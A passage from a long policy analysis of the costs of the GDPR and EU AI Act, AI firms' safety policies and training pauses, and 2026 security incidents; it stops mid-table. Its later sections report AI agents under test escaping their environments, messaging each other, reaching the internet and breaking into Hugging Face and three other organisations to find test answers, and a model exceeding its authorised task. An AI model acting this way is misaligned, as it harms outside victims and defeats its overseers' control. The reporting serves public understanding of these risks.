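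Smaller AI companies could still suffer indirectly, as small web vendors did when websites dropped them to protect themselves. A hospital or bank that is legally responsible for the AI it uses might choose a famous developer over a start-up with an equally safe model, even if the start-up is exempt from most rules. Legislators could look for this effect by tracking which models regulated businesses buy, as Johnson and colleagues tracked which vendors websites used.

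An AI law could also leave firms unsure what it requires, as the GDPR has. The GDPR requires "appropriate technical and organizational measures" and leaves firms to work out what those are. One German developer in the 2019 survey had removed several small apps because the legal situation seemed unclear and the risk was not worth taking. A duty to take "reasonable care" with an AI model, as in SB 1047, could make developers similarly cautious. A duty to publish a specified document should not have this effect, because developers can easily tell whether they have complied.

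The GDPR combines process rules, such as keeping records, with substantive limits on the use of personal data. In the German survey, 38% of developers who earned money from advertising said that their revenue had fallen, probably more because of the limits on data than because of record-keeping. The studies measure the effect of the whole package and do not separate the contributions of its parts, so the 47% fall in new apps is not a sound basis for forecasting the effects of an AI law that requires only disclosure.

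The GDPR figures could understate the cost of stricter AI laws. The GDPR does not generally require a company to get a regulator's approval before it releases a product, so research on it gives no estimate of what a six-month wait for an AI licence would cost. The research also doesn't help much in estimating the benefits of a frontier safety law. Privacy violations are common enough for researchers to count, at least in principle, but the main benefit of a frontier safety law would be a lower chance of a catastrophe that might never have happened even without the law.

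## The EU AI Act: forecast costs and the postponement of 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closer to prior approval than the GDPR does. Before selling a high-risk AI system, a company must show that the system meets the law's requirements. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its parts apply at different times, and the first high-risk duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law postponed them.

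### The tiers and their dates

The Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and, with limited exceptions, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which remain legal. Annex III covers sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, while Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and label deepfakes. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face almost no duties.

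The provider of a high-risk system must check its training data, keep records, explain the system to customers, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is accurate and robust. It must also run a quality-management system, which means written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. For most Annex III uses, providers assess their own compliance. Many Annex I products need an outside assessor, called a notified body.

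General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules, which legislators added to the Commission's 2021 proposal. Developers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the developer must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents.

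The dates below come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI is the July 2026 law that amended the AI Act.

| Part of the Act | Applies from | Change made by the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2, 2025 | None |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | None |
| Fines for providers of those models | August 2, 2026 | None |
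| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Generative systems already on sale have until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Bans on AI-made sexual images of real people without consent, and on child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 | New |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | December 2, 2027 | Postponed by 16 months |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | August 2, 2028 | Postponed by 12 months |

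The postponement affects the largest part of the law. Bird & Bird's *The AI Act Primarily Regulates High-Risk AI Systems* counts 42 non-administrative articles, of which 30 concern high-risk systems and six concern general-purpose models.

### Where the cost figures come from

Before proposing the Act, the Commission hired CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies to estimate what it would cost. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) imagined an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks the rules would create and used German government tables to estimate how long each would take. The total was 343 hours of work a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Extra staff, security testing and data added €18,300, which brought the annual cost to €29,277, or 17.2% of the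 development cost. Tests of accuracy and robustness made up more than a third of that annual cost.

Most of the experts at a workshop for the study thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. If the wage were twice as high, the total would be about €40,250, or 24% of the development cost. The estimate also leaves out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, but it includes the cost of work that many companies already do, such as checking that a product is accurate. Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and experience to reduce the cost by 36% by 2025, to €18,629. They based this saving on assumptions rather than measurements. They assumed that software companies would avoid half the cost, and that other industries would catch up with them to varying degrees.

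Some small companies would face costs far above the 17% average. Renda and colleagues estimated that setting up a quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. A start-up whose only product cost €170,000 to develop would spend more on the system than on the product. A company with several products could spread the cost across them, and one that already had such a system, as many makers of medical devices do, would pay much less.

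### The €31 billion headline

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington and Brussels, published a far more alarming estimate. Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) said the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Two months later CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), written by the original study's team, replied that Mueller had misused the study. The team suspected that he had applied its 17% figure to all European spending on AI.

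The arithmetic supports them. In the higher of the study's two market forecasts, European spending on AI grows from €15.5 billion in 2021 to €66.3 billion in 2025, a total of €182 billion over the period. Multiplying that total by 17.2% gives €31.3 billion, which would be the cost if the main duties applied to every AI system in Europe and no company had already done any of the required work. The study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk.

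The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. The lower figure in each range uses the study's more cautious market forecast.

| Share of AI spending that is high-risk | Cost for 2021–2025 if companies start from nothing | Cost after allowing for existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €13.6–31.3 billion | €10.4–24.2 billion |
| 58% | €7.9–18.2 billion | €6.0–14.0 billion |
| 25% | €3.4–7.8 billion | €2.6–6.1 billion |
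| 10% | €1.4–3.1 billion | €1.0–2.4 billion |

Accounting for existing practice lowers the estimated five-year cost by about a quarter, while changing the assumed share of systems covered changes it tenfold. Winston Harrington and colleagues found a milder version of this error in forecasts for environmental rules, which often got the unit cost about right but overestimated how much the rules would achieve.

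The 10% was a guess. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%, but later counts were higher. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified 18% of a sample of systems as high-risk and left another 40% unclear, so the true share could have been as high as 58%. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets* covered 628 German AI start-ups after the Act became law and found that 25% of those it could classify were high-risk. That study, funded partly through a Bavarian government programme, judged each start-up by its riskiest use of AI, so it probably overstates the share of systems that are high-risk. Even so, the cost could plausibly be two or three times the CEPS figure.

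According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended his total by saying that it included quality-management systems. Commission staff replied that counting them would be misleading, because most companies that make AI already have them. Yet 17.2% of the spending forecast, with nothing added for quality management, is €31.3 billion, which matches Mueller's total. Unless that is a coincidence, his total left those systems out.

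The lower totals are also incomplete because they exclude certification by an outside assessor, which Renda and colleagues priced at €16,800 to €23,000 per system. If every high-risk system needed it, the total cost at 10% coverage would rise by €1.8 billion to €2.5 billion, roughly doubling the high estimate. Most Annex III providers can assess themselves, so the real addition would be smaller. Renda and colleagues also describe €29,277 as an annual cost but multiply it only by the number of systems that each year's spending would buy. If companies have to pay again for systems they sold in earlier years, all the totals are too low.

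The drop in investment that Mueller claims, like his total, is smaller if fewer systems are high-risk. A 17% surcharge would leave a company with a fixed budget about 15% less to spend on development if all its systems were high-risk, but 1.7% less if a tenth of them were.

Both sides were wrong about the timing. The study assumed that the law would take effect in 2022, and its €31 billion forecast covers the years to 2025. By the end of 2025 the high-risk duties had not yet applied, so companies had spent money only on preparing for them.

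The 2021 study's figures still circulate. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, in The Parliament Magazine, gives an estimate by DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year. That is also the top of the study's range for the whole world in 2025. Its estimate for Europe was at most €726 million, about 4% of what Demirer and colleagues estimate the GDPR costs each year. When negotiators agreed on the Act, DIGITALEUROPE (2023) warned that companies would spend money on lawyers instead of AI engineers. This objection is harder to dismiss because the 2021 study left out legal fees, among other costs.

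### The Draghi report

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the Commission a report on why Europe was falling behind the United States. He counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and argued that they discouraged young companies from growing. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill*, which is critical of the Act, he called in a later speech for the Act's high-risk rules to be suspended.

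Regulation was only one of the causes Draghi gave in his report. European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters for data centres. Savings stayed in national banking systems instead of reaching risky new companies, and a start-up that wanted to sell across Europe had to deal with many national markets. Draghi estimated that the EU needed an additional €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year. Industry groups quote this figure in COCIR's *Joint industry statement on the AI Omnibus* to argue for lighter rules. The 2021 study's highest estimate of the AI Act's cost in 2025 is about a thousandth of that figure.

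The timing is also evidence against the AI Act as a cause of Europe's lag. Europe's productivity began to fall behind in the mid-1990s, and Draghi attributed most of the gap to Europe's failure to build large technology companies during the internet boom. The gap in AI start-up funding that Senator Cruz cited also opened before the Act became law. Martens (2024), in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier*, points out that Europe does better at AI patents and at training researchers, but that the results tend to go to the United States. He recommends a larger European market for venture capital. Scarce capital would explain why Europe has good research but weak companies, though rules that burden products more than research could produce the same pattern.

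Draghi's case is stronger against the EU's digital laws as a whole. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, found that each law was well targeted but that together they created significant complexity. A hospital supplier, for example, may have to satisfy the AI Act, the GDPR and the rules on medical devices for a single product. Draghi also said that the GDPR had raised data costs for European companies by 20% relative to their American counterparts. Demirer and colleagues found a similar rise, but it added less than 1% to total costs, even for software companies.

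### The burden on American companies

Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that the Act does more damage to the United States than to Europe. She writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies and runs the Center for Data Innovation. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese chatbots receive 0.03%. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably passed the 10^25 threshold, seven are American and one is European. She argues that American companies will therefore pay most of the compliance costs, while Chinese rivals can spend their money on innovation and on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

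She also objects that the maximum fine depends on a company's worldwide revenue from all its businesses. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and its AI business was bringing in about $13 billion a year. A fine at the top rate of 7% would be $19.7 billion, more than the AI business's annual revenue. That rate applies only to the banned practices. The maximum for breaches of the model duties is 3%, or about $8.5 billion, and regulators rarely fine anyone the maximum.

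Nagrath's figures measure exposure to the law and do not show that it has changed what any company does. American companies would pay the most because they have the largest sales in Europe, and a Chinese developer that won European customers would take on the same duties. Her point about other markets holds only if compliance costs enough to affect a company's plans elsewhere, and she names no investment or product that an American company has given up because of the Act.

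### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Under its proposal, the high-risk duties would have begun six or 12 months after it confirmed that technical standards were ready. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the Parliament rejected this and set fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Parliament adopted the final text on June 16, 2026, and the law entered into force on July 27.

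The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the delay on the grounds that the standards, the national authorities and the bodies meant to assess products were all late, which had made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". The standards matter because the Act sets broad goals, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and a company that follows an official standard can presume that it has met them. Without a standard, each company has to decide for itself what is accurate enough, and the regulator may disagree. In 2021 the Commission expected a large set of standards within three or four years.

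Officials also described the changes as a way to help European business. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, says the wider package will make the EU more competitive in technology. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, quotes similar phrases about simplification and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". She thinks the Act overregulates, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they give companies more time without easing their duties much.

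Some duties became lighter. Companies now have to support their staff in learning about AI, rather than guarantee that staff know enough about it. Smaller companies may use simpler documents and a quality-management system that suits their size. A narrower definition of "safety component" also takes some systems out of the high-risk tier. The duty to train staff had applied since February 2025, although an online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, states that legislators rolled back nothing already in force.

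Other parts of the law became stricter. The new ban on sexual deepfakes can apply to the maker of a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such pictures and the maker has not taken adequate precautions. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator, gained inspection powers. A company whose AI system becomes part of someone else's high-risk product now has more specific duties to provide information, technical access and help, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching them. These duties partly address the problem in Laufer and colleagues' model, where a developer leaves the safety work to its customers.

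### Written too early, or traded for growth

One explanation for the postponement is that the EU wrote detailed rules before anyone knew how to apply them. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in November 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force. Enforcing the rules in August 2026 would have required companies to pay lawyers to guess what later standards would require, and perhaps to do the work again.

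However, the rules for general-purpose models, which legislators wrote last and for the newest technology, began on schedule. They bind a few developers, and one office in Brussels enforces them. The high-risk rules depend on standards committees and on authorities in 27 countries. Their delay therefore seems to have depended less on how new the technology was than on how many institutions had to be ready.

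The other explanation is that the EU gave up protection in the hope of faster growth. Late standards do not explain why legislators weakened the duty to train staff or narrowed the definition of a safety component. The EU also had an alternative to postponement, because the Act lets the Commission write its own technical specifications if standards do not arrive, though that would have taken time too.

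The delay also reduces protection after the duties begin, because a high-risk system already on sale by then is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An employer could buy a hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 and use it for years without the Act's safeguards. Under the old timetable, hiring tools first sold from August 2026 would have had to comply.

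Based on the study's figures, at the 2025 level of spending, a 16-month delay would save companies roughly €0.5 billion to €1 billion if 10% of systems were high-risk, and €1.2 billion to €2.4 billion if 25% were. Nobody can give a comparable figure for harm, because reliable data on how often high-risk systems treat people unfairly are scarce.

Both explanations are partly right. The missing standards made the original date hard to keep, and the wish to reduce costs explains most of the other relief. The new bans and the surviving model duties are hard to reconcile with a general retreat from regulation. The preamble also promises the same level of protection as before and describes AI-made sexual images as violence against the people they depict. But those images were already widespread when legislators banned them, whereas the postponed duties were meant to prevent discrimination and accidents.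 The Omnibus therefore moved the Act slightly away from regulating before harm and towards regulating after it.

### Effects on products and investment

The clearest examples of AI products reaching Europe late involve laws other than the AI Act. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and European iPhone owners waited until April 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a model that handled both images and text, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute at the time was over using Europeans' posts as training data, which the GDPR governs.

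These cases support the claim that European digital rules can delay useful products by months, and they fit Draghi's complaint about the combined burden. They provide little evidence about the AI Act, which had not yet become law when Google, Apple and Meta made these decisions. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, allow a more direct test. Researchers could compare when new models become available in Europe and in the United States, if they separated delays caused by the AI Act from those caused by privacy or competition law.

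So far, the high-risk duties could have reduced investment only if investors avoided European companies because they expected the rules. Venture investment fell much less between the GDPR's adoption and the date it began to apply than it did afterwards, so investment figures from before December 2027 could understate the AI Act's eventual cost.

The new timetable will help researchers study the Act's effects. Hiring tools come under the rules eight months before medical devices do, so researchers can compare the two groups. The exemption for systems already on sale will make the results harder to interpret, because it gives companies a reason to launch high-risk systems just before the deadline. Launches could rise in late 2027 and fall in early 2028 even if the Act stops no products.

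## AI companies' own safety commitments under competition

While governments wrote, vetoed and postponed AI laws, the leading developers voluntarily adopted their own safety policies, which they can change at any time. The changes they have made show how much a company will give up for safety when its rivals may not do the same.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be. Each level had the safeguards needed to keep the risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer quotes the central promise, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time. But the 2023 text allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, and the October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards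 if another developer crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. If it did, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Semafor, more flexible responses replaced the fixed trigger. The newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap and for risk reports with outside review. In Casper and colleagues' terms, Anthropic gave up a substantive rule and kept process rules.

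Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that more than two years of experience had revealed the policy's shortcomings, and that it wanted more transparency and accountability. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Critics replied that a commitment matters most when it is hard to keep. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot. An honest conditional promise may still be better than an absolute one that nobody expects the company to keep. But the change makes Anthropic's later promises harder to rely on, and by July 8 the policy had already reached version 3.4.

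OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. The first version of its safety policy, from December 2023, ruled out releasing a model that still posed a high risk after safeguards. A new clause in the revised version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), states that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

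The reasoning behind the clause is that once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere, withholding it prevents little harm. This is plausible for misuse, because a criminal whom OpenAI turns away could use the rival's model, but much less plausible for accidents. If two models each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, releasing the second raises the chance of at least one disaster from 10% to 19%.

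Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause and quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on threats from advanced AI. The clause's conditions limit how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards. But if every developer adopted the same clause, the most careless one would set the standard for the rest, since each would only have to stay somewhat above it. Anthropic's version 3.0 is looser in that Anthropic can decline to pause simply because a rival is close behind, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released something dangerous.

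### A game between two firms

An invented example shows why companies that take the danger seriously might still make such exceptions. Two AI companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each can pause to improve safety or carry on. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one pauses, it keeps $40 billion and the other takes $60 billion. A disaster at either company destroys the whole market. The chance of a disaster is 20% if both carry on, 12% if one pauses and 4% if both pause.

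| Expected revenue, in billions | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A $48.0, B $48.0 | A $35.2, B $52.8 |
| A carries on | A $52.8, B $35.2 | A $40.0, B $40.0 |

A does better by carrying on whatever B does. It expects $52.8 billion rather than $48 billion if B pauses, and $40 billion rather than $35.2 billion if B carries on. B faces the same choice, so both carry on and expect $40 billion each. A rule that made both pause would give each $48 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how a company can sincerely ask for a rule that it won't follow alone.

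The result depends on how much business a company would lose by pausing alone. If it would lose less than about $4.5 billion to its rival, instead of $10 billion, each company would pause without any rule. A company with a long lead might lose that little, which fits Anthropic's decision to make pausing depend on its lead.

A common rule can also help both companies when a third competitor ignores it. They still do better under the rule than by racing, as long as the outsider takes less than $8.3 billion from each of them. That calculation leaves out any danger from the outsider's models, which could be the larger problem.

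Other companies could reasonably oppose the rule. If B starts with 30% of the market and expects to reach 40% by racing, it can expect $32 billion from racing but $28.8 billion under a rule that freezes market shares. With equal shares, a company that thinks the danger is a tenth as large would expect to gain only $0.8 billion from the common pause, and even a modest cost of pausing would outweigh that.

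In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that a serious accident at any frontier developer could hurt it through public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes another warning from the prospectus, that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors that do not adopt them.

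### What the companies stopped in 2026

The pauses of 2026 followed incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Anthropic's November announcement concerned pretraining, the earlier stage in which a new model learns from huge amounts of data.

| Company and date | What it stopped | Duration |
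|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | About two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until August 28 by OpenAI's account; a press report in September had it still on hold |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 6 to 11 days, until October 1 |
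| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

OpenAI's August pause ended before GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on September 3. It lasted a little more than two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the largest run restarted on August 28, but The Indian Express, writing after September 12, described that run as reportedly still on hold. Anthropic described its own August measures in an August 31 post, where it also said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

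The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI blocked internet access during training and had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting training. The pause brought some measurable safety benefit, although only OpenAI has confirmed that the fixes work.

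The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was different because it stopped a product. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorised task in internal tests. Withholding a nearly finished model loses a company sales almost at once, whereas it can keep selling its existing models while it delays training. Nobody has published an estimate of what the decision cost OpenAI.

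On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's longest halt to training of the year. He said that no security incident had caused it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft and to better align the model with its developers' intentions. The company may extend the delay if this work is not finished by January.

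Outsiders cannot confirm these dates. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. It accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic's prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay was presented as a warning to investors in October and as an example of responsible conduct in November.

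### What the pauses cost

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model for longer, from February to June 2026, and in October he wrote that this had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. In both cases Amodei is judging his own company's sacrifices, and as its chief executive he has a reason to overstate them.

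The staffing burden is more concrete. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and similar work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. The second group is about 2% of its 5,300 employees, but probably a much larger share of the people who can build a frontier model. Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Safak, and must pay whether or not it is training a new model. It can use idle chips to serve customers or for safety research, so a pause wastes only part of that money.

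Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which included its August pause, but the pause could still have cost it revenue. Suppose revenue would grow by 45% every quarter without a pause, and a six-week pause delays all later growth by six weeks. After the delay has taken full effect, revenue again grows by 45% a quarter, but on any given date it is about 16% lower than it would have been, or $2.6 billion lower for a quarter like the third.

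That estimate is high, since some growth comes from new customers for models already on sale, though not absurdly so, because more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. The loss would also come too late to appear in this year's accounts, because a model whose pretraining is delayed from November to January would not have earned anything in 2026 anyway.

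Slower growth is equally poor evidence that pausing was expensive. Anthropic's revenue had grown by 145% in the second quarter, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the slowdown that followed mainly to customers preferring OpenAI's models. OpenAI gained ground that quarter even though it had paused some of its own training. That suggests a two-week pause did little immediate damage, though OpenAI might have gained more without it.

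Rankings and share prices are also hard to interpret. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, and that Google says the last of them leads an index of coding agents. Google could have released them regardless of what Anthropic did, and Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the training delay. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, and investors who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay.

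A better test would compare each model's planned release date with its actual one, and separate delays for safety from ordinary delays. Companies do not publish their release schedules, but evaluators working inside the companies could record the dates without revealing trade secrets. Regulators could then measure how long precaution delays releases by the developers that frontier laws are meant to bind.

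### Calls for a shared limit

In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for a shared limit in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei (2026) took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that developers slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were the July attack by OpenAI's agents and the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors.

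In 2023 he saw little sense in a pause, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. His reason at least refers to evidence about the danger, unlike the reasons executives gave for weakening their earlier pledges.

His plan has three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and a limit on speed, and governments would seek agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Sam Altman said he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, but he made no commitment on speed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and the details needed work.

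Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. He suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026. His position is consistent, since a company can value caution and still want to decide for itself when to slow down. It also suits a company that is behind, like B in the example with unequal shares. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. A general slowdown could make catching up even harder.

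AI companies willing to slow down their products may look like a cartel if they agree to do so with competitors. In *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advise AI developers on how to reduce that risk. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination will need government support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the White House accord did not address the speed of development.

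Evaluators matter because a company that cannot tell whether its rivals have paused will tend to assume they have not. Anthropic says it has begun working with evaluators. But thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their own intellectual property.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Officials could block the training or use of a model that failed to meet them. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its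 own, with an exemption for safety research.

The length of the wait matters most if AI improves itself very quickly. If each model took 30 days to produce a better one, a company could go through 12 generations in a year. A 14-day wait would reduce that to eight, a 60-day wait to four and a 90-day wait to three. If a generation took six months, the 14-day wait would slow progress by only about 7%. Companies could keep working with their older models during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as exempt safety work.

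### Whether the leaders are protecting themselves

Many people suspect that leading developers want regulation because it would burden smaller rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, wrote that rules designed for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents shut out everyone else, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would have no direct duties. But start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them, as Lawfare notes in discussing laws with a $500 million revenue threshold.

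Whether the suspicion is right depends on the duty. Audits and secure computing facilities are largely fixed costs, so they would favour Anthropic over a newcomer. A waiting period would mostly have the opposite effect, because it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones and so would hold back the leader while followers caught up. The leader might accept that in exchange for a lower risk of disaster, but probably not as a way to entrench itself.

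Freely downloadable models give more reason than start-ups do to suspect that AI companies have a commercial motive for supporting regulation. These models trail the best closed models by only about four months, according to Epoch AI research cited by Yeni Safak. On one platform for developers, they handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic told investors that this kind of competition threatens its business. A law that let officials block models without adequate safeguards could fall hardest on these rivals, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. That is also a safety problem, so there are both commercial and public-interest reasons to support such a law.

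Other parts of Amodei's proposal do not look like a bid for protection. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says that complying with a federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted to limit its legal burdens would ask for the reverse on both points, as CCIA did when it lobbied to displace state laws. The proposal would also hurt Anthropic's own plans. By thezvi's reading, the company's prospectus presents self-improving AI as the core of the business and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

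But a company gives up almost nothing by supporting a bill that is unlikely to pass, and Trump had already refused a slowdown when Amodei published his proposal. Anthropic would provide stronger evidence if it kept backing a waiting period once Congress was close to enacting one, or if it extended its own wait from 14 days to the 60 it wants everyone to observe.

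## After the security incidents of 2026

Supporters of regulating after harm assume that the public will learn of the harm fairly soon, and that courts or legislators will then act before something worse happens. The AI break-ins of 2026 tested both assumptions. AI agents escaped companies' test environments and attacked other organisations, though nobody had told them to. The known damage was small, so the incidents were the kind of early warning that supporters of waiting hope to learn from.

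### How the break-ins came to light

Between July 11 and July 13, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained some private data and passwords. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the models the company hosts for the public.

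Hugging Face itself discovered the intrusion and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its model on July 20, a day after a security alert, and admitted its role on July 21 (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another, both of which should have been impossible. The managers who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant the messages were, and testing resumed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

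Anthropic started looking for similar incidents two days after OpenAI's admission. Chan's (2026) *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that the earliest break-ins dated from April and that two of the three victims had not noticed anything.

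| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
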